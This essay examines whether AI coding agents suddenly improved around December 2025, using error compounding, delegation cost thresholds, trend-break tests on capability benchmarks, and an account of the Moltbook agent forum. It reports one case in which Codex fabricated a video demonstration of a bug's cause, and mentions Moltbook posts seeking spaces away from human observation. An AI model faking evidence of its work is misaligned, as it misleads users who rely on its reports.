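| Meaning | The sentence rewritten | Evidence against it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level jump | The agents released in November and December 2025 were well above the earlier trend, and progress then continued at its old pace. | The new models lie on the old trend line. | Time horizons and the ECI, checked for a one-off rise |
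| Slope change | Agents have improved faster since December than they did before. | The pace is the same before and after. | The same two series, checked for a lasting change of pace |
| Usefulness threshold | Since December, giving an agent a typical programming task has cost less time than doing it by hand, and before December it cost more. | Agents still cost more time than they save, or already saved time in the autumn. | Measured working time and finished software, and how much supervision the agents needed |
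| Change in what people notice | In December, many programmers discovered what agents had been able to do for months. | The summer's agents fail at the same tasks under the same conditions. | Use and revenue, compared with the scores of older and newer models on fixed tasks |

More than one of these claims can be true, since a level jump would push many people over their thresholds at once. But evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. A claim about usefulness can be true even if the trend line is smooth, and a surge in customers doesn't show that the models improved faster.

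Karpathy's statements support more than one version of the claim. He denied that this was "progress as usual", which suggests a level jump or a slope change. He also wrote of a "threshold of coherence" and said that agents were "well past enough" to disrupt how programmers work, which suggests a usefulness threshold. In January, The Decoder reports, he made a claim about what people notice, guessing that at least a tenth of engineers were going through the same change while public awareness was in the low single digits.

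### How errors compound

Steady progress can feel sudden because errors compound. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and one wrong step ruins it. If each step succeeds 98 percent of the time, the whole job succeeds about 13 percent of the time (0.98^100). At 99.5 percent per step, it succeeds about 61 percent of the time. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of any agent. On a benchmark of single steps, the gain would be only 1.5 percentage points, which looks like stagnation, but users would see the agent go from failing most jobs to completing most of them.

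Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same reasoning to work out how long a task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability p, then t steps in a row succeed with probability p^t. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for t gives

t = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that is 98 percent reliable on each step has about a 50 percent chance of completing a 34-step task. At 99.5 percent reliability, it has the same chance of completing a 138-step task, so cutting the error rate to a quarter makes the task about four times as long. If developers halve the error rate every seven months, this length, the 50 percent horizon, also doubles every seven months. That is about the pace METR found over the long run, and such steady growth has no turning point.

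Progress at that pace is less sudden than one might expect, though. If agents complete a task 50 percent of the time in November, they will complete it 57 percent of the time in January. The rise from 13 to 61 percent takes two halvings of the error rate, or 14 months. Compounding explains quite well why long tasks become feasible over a year or so, but it can't explain on its own why Karpathy changed how he worked in a few weeks.

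The formula holds only if every step is equally reliable and the agent never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first condition with a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Later steps were less reliable than earlier ones. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more new mistakes, and larger models were no less affected.

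Models that reason at length before they answer did not have this weakness. GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps in a single turn, and the next best, Claude Sonnet 4, completed 432. A new training method can therefore remove a whole type of error, which could produce a real level jump. But such models were common before November 2025, so this improvement doesn't explain what programmers reported that winter.

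The second condition is false for coding agents, which can test their own work. If an agent makes a mistake in 2 percent of its steps but catches and repairs three out of four, only 0.5 percent of the steps leave an error in place. The 100-step job then succeeds 61 percent of the time instead of 13 percent. Better checking can raise the success rate as much as better coding, and how well an agent checks its work depends partly on its harness.

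### When handing over a task pays

A gain of a few points can be enough to reverse a decision. Suppose that a programmer could do a task alone in T minutes. Giving it to an agent costs r minutes to write the instructions and review the result, whether or not the agent succeeds. If the agent fails, the programmer spends c minutes cleaning up and then does the task by hand after all. With a success rate of p, handing over the task costs on average

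r + (1 − p)(T + c)

This is less than T, the cost of working by hand, when

p > (r + c) / (T + c)

For an invented task with T = 60, r = 20 and c = 30, the threshold is 50/90, or 56 percent. At a success rate of 50 percent, a delegated task takes 65 minutes on average, so a sensible programmer works by hand. At 60 percent it takes 56 minutes, and the programmer should delegate every task of this type. An observer would see a complete change of habit, much like Karpathy's move from 20 to 80 percent agent use, although the agent improved by only ten points and saves only four minutes per task. The saving is large only when the success rate is well above the threshold. At 90 percent, the same task takes 29 minutes.

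The threshold also varies widely between tasks. A programmer who barely knows Rust might need ten hours to write a small Rust program, one hour to describe and check it, and half an hour to clean up after a failure. Using an agent then saves time on average if it succeeds more than 14 percent of the time. In old code that a company depends on, a one-hour task might take 40 minutes to specify and review, and a failure might take two hours to clean up, which raises the threshold to 89 percent. This difference would explain Osmani's suggestion that Karpathy's flip may hold more for new or personal projects. It would also explain how Karpathy could use agents every day in October and still find them "not net useful" on nanochat.

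The rule can be adapted to projects that nobody would have done by hand, which Karpathy considered his main gain. For these projects, T is the most time the programmer would have been willing to spend on the result, and the programmer gives up after a failure.

A harder problem is that the rule works only if review catches every failure. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a case from mid-2025 in which its author asked Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and produced a video that seemed to show the feature working before the change and failing after it. The author repeated the steps by hand and found the demonstration was fake. Anyone who had trusted the video would have recorded a success. Failures like this make agents more expensive than they appear and lead users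 to overestimate p.

Users also have few tasks to judge by. Suppose someone gives an agent 20 tasks when it succeeds half the time, and 20 more when it succeeds 60 percent of the time. They can expect about ten successes and then about twelve, but roughly one time in three, the second batch will go no better than the first. If programmers really noticed an improvement within a few weeks, either the improvement was larger than this or they were responding to something other than the success rate.

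The spread of thresholds also makes it harder to explain everything by steady progress. If agents improved steadily and thresholds ranged from 14 to 89 percent, programmers would have switched one by one over a year or more. The published accounts are not a random sample, but many of them put the change between November and January. That suggests a jump in the agents' ability, a change in conditions that affected many people at once, or programmers persuading one another to try agents.

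### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

AI researchers had already argued about sudden jumps in ability, but between models of different sizes rather than different dates. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, but scores rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases.

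In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If an answer has L digits, each right with probability p, and counts only when all of them are right, its score is roughly p^L, so a smooth improvement in p produces a sharp bend in the score. They took GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems and rescored the same answers with partial credit, based on how many pieces of each answer were wrong, and the jumps turned into smooth curves. With more test questions, even the small models did slightly better than chance. A short test can miss this, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will usually score zero on 100 questions. They also found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing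 scores.

They then produced a jump on purpose. They trained networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly. When they counted only the images whose error was below a cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact scoring might make small compounding gains look like emergence. They doubted this was the full explanation, because jumps also appeared in multiple-choice tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing too. For one family of models, the jumps disappeared when they scored the probability the model gave to each option.

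Schaeffer put this more strongly in public than in the paper. He told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric", but the paper says it does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergent abilities.

Later research supports the more cautious version. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models during training and found that their scores on two broad exams began to rise only once their error in predicting text fell below a certain level. This threshold remained when the researchers scored probabilities instead of right and wrong answers. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object to the partial credit itself.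 A model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724 has only one digit wrong, but it is off by 7,000. However, they also report that Sun and Wang compared thousands of models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) partly reconciles these results. Its researchers trained many small models on addition, varying the random choices made at the start of training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one good and one bad, with few in between. A researcher who trains one model at each size may therefore see a jump or a smooth rise, depending on luck. According to Berti and colleagues, the chance of landing in the good group grew smoothly with size, so progress was gradual across the whole population even though it was abrupt for a single model. The models were small and the tasks artificial, and nobody knows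 how well the finding applies to commercial models. But companies also release their models one at a time, so a single lucky training run might look like a turning point.

Somebody deciding whether to use an agent may not care that a jump in its score comes from the scoring method. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the mathematical form of a score is only part of the question, and that what it means for mastering the task also matters. For example, a phone number with nine of its ten digits right still reaches the wrong person. When users need the whole answer to be right, an all-or-nothing score measures what they need, and smooth progress inside the model can make the product useful fairly quickly. The sharp curve then accurately shows how useful the model has become, even though it is misleading about how the model changed.

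In programming, whether value rises smoothly or jumps at a threshold depends largely on c, the effort of cleaning up. A nearly finished program that needs ten minutes of repair is worth almost as much as a finished one, so value rises smoothly as programs get closer to finished. A program with a hidden fault can be worth less than nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no study on whether human judgement has such thresholds. The delegation rule gives a reason to expect them in people's behaviour, because a programmer either hands over a task or doesn't.

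The cause of a jump still matters for prediction. If it came from gains in single-step reliability compounding over many steps, anybody who tracked that reliability could have predicted the jump, and could estimate when agents will manage longer tasks. If the ability itself appeared abruptly, earlier measurements would have been little help in predicting it.

### Changes outside the model

Agents can also become more useful while the model stays the same. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) asks models to write programs that simulate three-dimensional scenes, and scores fall as the number of steps grows. On one group of tasks, the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 dropped sharply at around five steps, but fell more gradually when the model ran inside Claude Code. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held up best inside Codex. *Agentic test processes* concludes that a reasonable setup is at least as important as the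 newest model, but its evidence is one person's experience of looking for bugs with agents and a friend's complaint about false reports.

Karpathy credited the models, writing in his January post that their intelligence suddenly felt far ahead of the tools and working habits around them. To check this, someone would have to run the September model and the November model in both the September and December versions of the same harness. If the old model does nearly as well as the new one in the new harness, most of the improvement came from the harness. If only the new model in the new harness does well, Fowler was right to credit the combination.

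A lower price also reduces the threshold. The fee for an attempt is part of r, because the user pays it whether or not the agent succeeds. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it charged a third as much per unit of text as it had for its previous Opus model. If the fee for the invented one-hour task fell from the equivalent of nine minutes of the programmer's time to three, the threshold would fall from 66 to 59 percent. An agent that succeeded 60 percent of the time would become worth using without improving. A price cut matters less to people who pay a fixed monthly subscription, unless their usage limits also rise.

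The Christmas break gave people time to notice what agents could do, but also time to practise using them. If a programmer learns to write better instructions and review faster, so that r falls from 20 minutes to 10, the threshold for the same task drops from 56 to 44 percent. Within two weeks, an agent with a 50 percent success rate goes from wasting the programmer's time to saving it, and the programmer will probably say that the agent improved.

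The holiday is a weaker explanation for people who, like Karpathy, had used agents all autumn. He can't simply have discovered in December what agents could do, though he may have become better at using them. Programmers who kept their instructions from a failed attempt in August can separate improvement in the model from improvement in their own skill by giving those exact instructions to both the August model and the December model.

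## Testing the trend for a break

Giving the same instructions to an August model and a December model shows which one is better, but not whether progress changed pace between them. A jump in level or a change in slope is a departure from an earlier trend, so anyone who claims one needs measurements that start well before the supposed break. Economists face the same problem when they test whether growth slowed after an oil crisis, and AI researchers have adopted their method.

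### One line or two

The test starts with choosing a measure and a scale. A linear plot of METR's time horizons in minutes shows almost all of the growth in the last year or two. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height, the same points lie close to a straight line. People usually read a straight line as steady progress, so the choice of scale partly determines what counts as steady.

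For the ECI, the scale comes out of the calculation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. They assume that a model of capability C, tested on a benchmark of difficulty D, gets

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best match all the known scores. The search does not use release dates, so it does not force C to rise steadily over time.

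The researcher then fits one straight line to the whole series, followed by two separate lines, one for the models before a possible break and one for the models after it. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they are more flexible. The Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, checks whether they fit better than their flexibility alone would explain. If S₁ is the sum of the squared distances from the points to the single line, S₂ is the same sum for the two lines and n is the number of models, then

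F = [(S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [S₂ / (n − 4)]

The 2 is the number of parameters the second line adds (a height and a slope), and the 4 is the total number of parameters in both lines. If the pace never changed, F will usually be near 1.

Researchers rarely know the date of a break beforehand, so they calculate F for every possible date and keep the largest. Searching many dates makes a large F more likely to appear by chance. To correct for this, they generate thousands of artificial series with no break by scattering the real deviations at random around the single line. They find the largest F in each series the same way and count how often it exceeds the one from the real data. Testing only December 2025 because Karpathy named it doesn't quite avoid the problem, since he had already used the models when he chose that month.

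Even a convincing F statistic shows only that two lines fit the past data better than one. A flexible curve can fit old data closely and still predict the next model's result badly. A stronger test is to fit each curve to the early models only, use it to predict the later models' results, and compare the errors, because the later results can't influence the fit.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fits eight curves to each of four measures of AI progress and judges the curves by how well they predict. The measures are the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 percent horizon, and two indices built for the study, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, which tests whether models can write working machine-learning code. The curves range from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.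 The others include a line with one break, several curves that bend upwards gradually, and a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models (those that work through a problem at length before they answer) and one for all other models.

They fitted each curve to the models released up to some date in 2024 or early 2025, predicted the results of the next six months and recorded the error. Then they added one more model and repeated these steps until they had used all the data. This method is called expanding-window validation. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly because more frequent releases can look like faster progress, and checked whether removing a few data points changed which curve performed best.

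On three of the four measures, the single straight line predicted worse than curves that allowed for a speed-up. The pair of lines did best. Reasoning models started from a higher level than the others and improved two to three times as fast, so the trend changed in both level and slope. But OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, more than a year before the winter that Willison and Karpathy wrote about.

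There is good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence of how fast it is now, because several of the gradually bending curves also predicted well. The evidence also doesn't isolate the cause, because within a few months companies began training models to reason, used more reinforcement learning (training by reward for correct results) and let models compute for longer per answer.

WeirdML was the exception, where a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not targeted. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real break. The other three measures lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, which companies can easily train for because a computer can check the answers. This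 is a serious limitation for Shumer's extension of his claim from programmers to lawyers, though it matters little for a claim about coding agents.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the speed-up in the ECI to 8 April 2024. The researchers took the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025, and tried 5,000 possible dates for a bend in an otherwise straight line. At the best date, the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, which they describe as a 90 percent acceleration. They then repeated the search many times on random resamples of the models. The date fell between March 2023 and August 2024 in 90 percent of these repeats, so the exact day means little. The size of the speed-up was similarly uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

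Even the end of that range comes before o1-preview. One likely reason is that the method required the two lines to meet. If reasoning models brought a jump, the line would have to steepen earlier to reach them. The same analysis of METR's horizons found a smaller speed-up, 40 percent, in October 2024. Neither date is evidence against a further break in December 2025, because the researchers did not search the last tenth of the dates, and their data ended that month.

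### The winter of 2025 on the ECI

A later Epoch AI table, with data up to 1 September 2026, can be used to test for a break during the winter itself. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for other models. GPT-5 Pro, released on 7 October 2025, scores 150.3, and Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, scores 162.5. That is a rise of 12.2 points in 245 days, or about 18 points a year. GPT-6 Astra's score in September continued the rise at about that pace.

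Whether 18 points a year is an acceleration depends on the comparison:

| Earlier period starts with | Later period starts with | Points a year before | Points a year after, to Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 9.5 | 18.2 |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 13.6 | 18.2 |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 15.8 | 14.9 |

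The same scores therefore support a near doubling, a speed-up of a third and a slight slowdown. The results differ because o1 was unusually good for its date, while GPT-5 Pro scored barely higher than GPT-5 had two months earlier. A writer who starts the old trend at a high point and the new one at a low point will find an acceleration, even without meaning to mislead.

Using all the models avoids this. Thirteen reasoning models in the table set a record when they came out. A Chow scan of those 13 puts the best break at GPT-5 Pro, with a pace of 14 points a year before it and 18 from then on. (This was calculated from the table and is not an Epoch AI result.) The F statistic is 3.8. Under the usual assumptions, a value that large would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time if the break date had been chosen in advance, and more often when the date is found by searching for the best one.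 The result hints at a modest speed-up but is not enough to establish one.

Extending the earlier trend supports the same conclusion. A straight line fitted to the six record-setting models up to GPT-5 and extended from August 2025 predicts a score of 155.1 for 11 December, which matches the score of GPT-5.2 Pro, released that day. For 9 June, when Claude Fable 5 came out, the line predicts 162.0, and the model scores 162.5. The match is partly luck, because including GPT-5 Pro in the fit makes the two predictions 1.2 and 2.4 points too low. But with either line, the best models of that winter scored close to what the old trend predicted.

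Claude Opus 4.5, which Fowler credited with the change, has an ECI of 150.0, the same as GPT-5 and about four points below the trend line. But the ECI combines many skills, so an unusually good coding model could have an ordinary score. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a benchmark that requires understanding images. The index is strong evidence against a sudden general advance that winter, but much weaker evidence against an advance in coding agents.

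### METR's doubling times

Time horizons are a closer measure of what coding agents do, because most of METR's tasks involve software. In January 2026, METR calculated that the 50 percent horizon had doubled every 196 days since the series began in 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. A single speed-up in 2024 could produce this pattern without any further acceleration, because all three periods include everything since 2024. The figures therefore provide little evidence about whether the trend changed the following winter.

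A closer test is to compare GPT-5, from August 2025, with Opus 4.5, from November. In the METR data that Epoch AI reproduces, their horizons on the original tasks are 137 and 289 minutes, which means a doubling every 101 days. METR then revised the set of tasks, and in its January table the horizons are 214 and 320 minutes, which means a doubling every 188 days. So depending on the tasks, the pace from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 is either nearly the fastest or nearly the slowest in METR's own list. Each horizon is also very uncertain. For Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, the interval runs from under two hours to more than 20 hours.

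Testing for a break is much harder than measuring a trend, as METR's correction in March 2026 shows. It reduced the values of recent models by up to 20 percent, or about a third of a doubling. Over two years of doubling every 89 days, a 20 percent cut would lengthen the doubling time only to about 93 days. But the whole rise from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 in the January table was less than six-tenths of a doubling, so the same cut to Opus 4.5 alone would remove more than half of it.

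The strongest sign of a speed-up in METR's series came in February, when Opus 4.6 roughly doubled the record of GPT-5.2, a model less than two months older. Checking whether that was the start of a faster trend requires results from more models, but METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It reported the value for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March, as "at least 16 hours", a lower bound that can't be used to fit a trend line. That leaves very few usable points for testing whether horizons grew faster after December than before.

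### A curve that levels off

METR assumes that horizons grow exponentially when it calculates doubling times. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, propose an S-curve instead, which rises slowly, then steeply, and finally levels off. They fitted one to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. The S-curve is steepest on 6 June 2025. If it is right, agents' improvement was already slowing when programmers began to report a breakthrough.

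This comparison is weaker evidence for the S-curve than it appears. The S-curve has three adjustable parameters to the exponential's two, which makes a close fit easier. METR also fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues measure errors in minutes, so the longest horizons dominate the result. Estimating GPT-5's 137-minute horizon wrong by 10 percent adds more than seven times as much squared error as estimating GPT-4's 5-minute horizon at 10 minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the errors are not directly comparable and that they tested the fit on the same data they used to make it. They present the curve as a plausible alternative, not as a rigorous forecast.

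The curve can still be tested as a forecast against later models. An S-curve is steepest halfway to its ceiling. This one is steepest in June 2025, when the best models had horizons of around 100 minutes, so its ceiling should be roughly 200. Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the data, reached 289 minutes on the same tasks. Given the wide interval, that result alone would not refute the curve, but METR has since measured horizons of many hours, so this particular S-curve was wrong.

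The paper's second model treats a horizon as the product of two abilities, one from basic training and one from training to reason, each following its own S-curve. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of S-curves spaced out over time keeps growing until the last one levels off. This growth can look like a single exponential trend. In their fit of the model, basic ability grew fastest in November 2024, and reasoning ability was projected to grow fastest in June 2026.

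If this is roughly right, the line on METR's logarithmic chart stays straight only if a new technique arrives whenever an old one runs out, and the line alone would not show that a gap was coming. The evidence for the model is thin, since it has more parameters than METR's curve and is fitted to few AI systems. But it explains why the trend's having lasted for years is some reason, though not an overwhelming one, to expect it to continue for another year.

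### A break in December 2025

The most direct evidence for the date Karpathy named appeared in October 2026. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests "experimental research taste", meaning how well a model designs experiments on a given machine-learning problem and learns from the results. Its eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences. The model under test describes each experiment to a separate coding agent, always based on Claude Opus 4.8, which writes the code, runs it on a single processor and reports back. Each run may use up to 40 hours of processor time. Jaffe and Sherburn had 24 human experts work under the same conditions, at least two per task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard for comparison.

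After discarding results that broke the rules, they scored the runs in two ways. The performance multiplier compares the quality of the final results, so a model that does as well as the expert gets 1. The compute multiplier compares the processor time needed to reach the same quality. If the expert used 40 hours of processor time to reach a result that the model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

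Among 20 models released since 2023, the compute multiplier rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 2.30 for Claude Opus 5.5. Until 11 December 2025, the day GPT-5.2 came out, it doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. F is 26.5 for a break at that date, and after the correction for the search, chance would produce a value at least that large less than once in 1,000 times. But the performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant break.

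The correction also matters for the performance multiplier, because without it Jaffe and Sherburn could have announced two breaks. The multiplier's largest F was 7.2, again on 11 December. With the 17 leading models they used for their trend lines, an F that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time for a date chosen in advance, but 12 percent of the time after allowing for the search across dates.

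The sample is small, with only six of the 17 models predating GPT-5.2, so the earlier doubling time could be anything from 6.6 to 54 months. The result also depends a good deal on which eight tasks Jaffe and Sherburn wrote, since a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude from one task to another. To test this, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with randomly drawn tasks and runs, choosing the best date each time. They got 11 December in 48 percent of the draws and the release of GPT-5.4, in March 2026, in another 20 percent. Most of the rest gave the dates of nearby releases such as Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.5. The speed-up is therefore fairly secure, but its date could be off by several months.

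Jaffe and Sherburn's method of joining the series is another possible weakness. Weak models may not match even the expert's first attempt, and all models below that level get the same multiplier. The comparison also gives models no credit for going beyond the expert's best result. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use GPT-4, the experts and Claude Opus 5.0 as reference points, compare each model with the reference nearest to it in time, and convert the results into a single scale. The conversion depends on how much better one reference is than the next, and that ratio varies up to ninefold between tasks.

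A faulty conversion could create a false break on the date when the reference changes. But under their rule, the reference changes in about December 2024 and June 2026, well away from the break. They compared all the models directly with the experts and tried other ways of making the chain. The typical doubling time after the break stayed between 2.5 and 3 months in every version. Leaving out the two newest models weakened the result most, but 82 percent of the draws still showed a break. The reference points are therefore unlikely to explain the break.

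The break is harder to connect with what programmers reported. Opus 4.5, the model Woolf tried at Thanksgiving, has a compute multiplier of 0.12, the same as GPT-5, so it belongs to the slow period. The faster period begins two and a half weeks later with GPT-5.2 (0.28). More importantly, Jaffe and Sherburn designed the test to exclude coding ability, and a model could program very well and still choose poor experiments. Their result supports the idea that something sped up around the turn of the year, but it cannot show that coding agents began to work.

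### Why the two scores disagree

The two multipliers gave different results on the same runs largely because long experiments bring diminishing returns. Suppose an expert gets 90 percent of the way to the final result in 10 hours and spends another 30 hours on the last tenth. A model that takes all 40 hours to get 90 percent of the way has a compute multiplier of 0.25. A model that matches the expert has a multiplier of 1, so improving the result by about 11 percent quadruples the multiplier. Similarly, in the actual runs, the final result improved by about 13 percent between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, from 1.01 to 1.14, while the compute multiplier rose from 0.84 to 2.30. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that the doubling time after the break gets longer when they cut the runs short, as one would expect if the flat end of the expert's curve produces part of the acceleration.

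Longer thinking may contribute too, because the compute multiplier counts only the processor time that the experiments use. A model's thinking time between experiments is not counted, though the whole run has a generous limit of 120 hours. Opus 5.0 scored 0.58 on its lowest thinking setting and 1.29 on its highest. If newer models make better use of this uncounted time, their multipliers rise faster than they would if all models had the same thinking allowance. This is still a real gain for a laboratory that is short of processors.

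The disagreement is one case of a general objection that capability has no natural scale. If a horizon grows from one hour to two, then four, then eight, at equal intervals, progress is accelerating when measured in hours but steady when measured in doublings. Rescaling can turn a straight line into a curve without changing the order of the models, so their ranking can't show which scale to use. The ECI has the same problem, since its scale depends on the S-shaped function that Ho and colleagues assumed, and they admit that it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means. A critic can therefore argue that an apparent acceleration in progress comes from the choice of scale.

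That goes too far, because a smooth rescaling bends a line gradually and can't produce a jump or a sharp corner in a particular month. The objection is therefore weaker against a claim of sudden change than against a claim of general acceleration. In practice this distinction is of limited use, because with 13 or 17 models a corner and a gentle bend look much the same.

An analyst can also choose the scale to suit a purpose. Someone planning a research budget cares about processor time, so the compute multiplier is the right measure for that decision, and its acceleration is real. A customer who wants the best possible result cares about final quality, which did not accelerate. The choice of scale is fair as long as the analyst makes it before looking at the trend. For Karpathy's claim, the right measure would be the success rate on ordinary programming tasks or the working time an agent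 saves, but none of these series tracks either directly.

### How soon a change would show

Ho and colleagues estimated how long a real change in pace takes to become visible. They generated artificial benchmark results in which capability suddenly began rising twice as fast, and counted the speed-up as detected when the second trend line was sufficiently steeper than the first. With moderate noise and all models speeding up together, they detected the doubling within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect, and raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average.

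The same method also raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran it on generated data with no change of pace, it detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. If one period in five really contained a doubling of pace and the method detected every one, only about 40 percent of its alarms would be correct. On the real data, it placed a break in April 2024 with a speed-up of 1.95 times, just short of the factor of two that Ho and colleagues required. It therefore formally missed the one acceleration that later work supports, which is a good reason to treat its results as grounds for a closer look rather than as conclusive.

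These delays are short enough that a break in the winter of 2025 can now be tested for. If the pace of general progress had doubled on 11 December, the ECI would have gained an extra 14 points a year, or about 7 points by Claude Fable 5's release in June. The model scored only 0.4 to 2.4 points above the old trend, depending on where that trend ends, so a doubling is very unlikely. A speed-up of a third could have happened, but it would have added only about 2 points by June. That is too little to confirm yet, because the 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5 alone runs from 159.3 to 165.8.

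## Checking how much the system did on its own

In the tests behind the trend lines, a person has already chosen the task and written the check. The stories that persuade people are usually about something bigger, such as a web browser written by agents or a religion that they founded over a weekend. To judge a demonstration like that, a reader needs to know how much of the choosing, planning, doing, checking and correcting the agents did, and how often the same attempt would fail. Seven questions cover most of this:

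1. Who chose the task, and how exactly did they describe it?
2. What help did the harness give, such as a ready-made plan or tests that people had written?
3. How often did people step in, and over what?
4. How many attempts did they discard?
5. Who checked the result, and how?
6. What did it cost in money, computing and people's time?
7. Can somebody else repeat it, or at least run the result?

For the question about people stepping in, *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), which deals with agents for chemistry, proposes a human-intervention rate:

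R = number of mandatory human gates / number of consequential decisions

A gate is a point where the process has to wait for a person. If a project involves 40 consequential decisions and the agent needs approval for four of them, the rate is 10 percent. The rate leaves out unplanned help, such as an engineer restarting an agent that got stuck. It also weights every decision equally, so it greatly understates the person's role if one of the four decisions was what to build.

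*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) recommends recording computing use, elapsed time and the number of questions put to people. It also recommends comparing the agents with people doing the same work and with a mixture of people and agents. Without that comparison, readers can't judge whether spending $20,000 or 11 days was worthwhile.

Discarded attempts are the easiest to hide. If an agent succeeds one time in ten, somebody who tries 20 times has an 88 percent chance of filming at least one success. Even people who keep every run can draw the wrong conclusion if they have only a few. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a test of "caveman mode", an instruction that makes an agent write in clipped phrases, supposedly to save money. After two runs of one task, the average cost was $12.45 with the instruction and $40.38 without it. After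 50 runs, the averages were $17.97 and $24.21, so the saving fell from more than two-thirds to about a quarter.

### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum meant only for AI agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that wakes an agent at regular intervals. Within days, accounts were debating their own consciousness, founding a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and posting manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Karpathy called it "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, and shared a post asking for places where agents could talk without humans watching. MIT Technology Review later found that a person pretending to be a bot had written that post, according to Business Today (2026).

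The security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. The number of agents was meaningless as a measure of the site's size, because anybody could register agents by the million and Moltbook had no way to check that a poster was an AI. The ratio of agents to owners doesn't show who wrote the posts, since somebody with 88 agents may have left them all to run unattended.

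Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to tell human-driven accounts from autonomous ones by their posting rhythm. An OpenClaw agent would check Moltbook every four hours or so, decide whether to post, and go dormant again. A person can prompt an agent at any moment, which disturbs the rhythm. Li measured the disturbance with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

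For example, an account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has an average gap of 4 hours and a CoV of about 0.2. An account with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours has the same average, but its CoV is about 1.4. Li classed accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in the first two weeks, the method classified 15.3 percent as autonomous, 54.8 percent as human-influenced and 29.9 percent as unclear. The remaining accounts, 82 percent of the total, had posted too rarely to classify. The method therefore found signs of autonomy in under 3 percent of all accounts and signs of human influence in about 10 percent.

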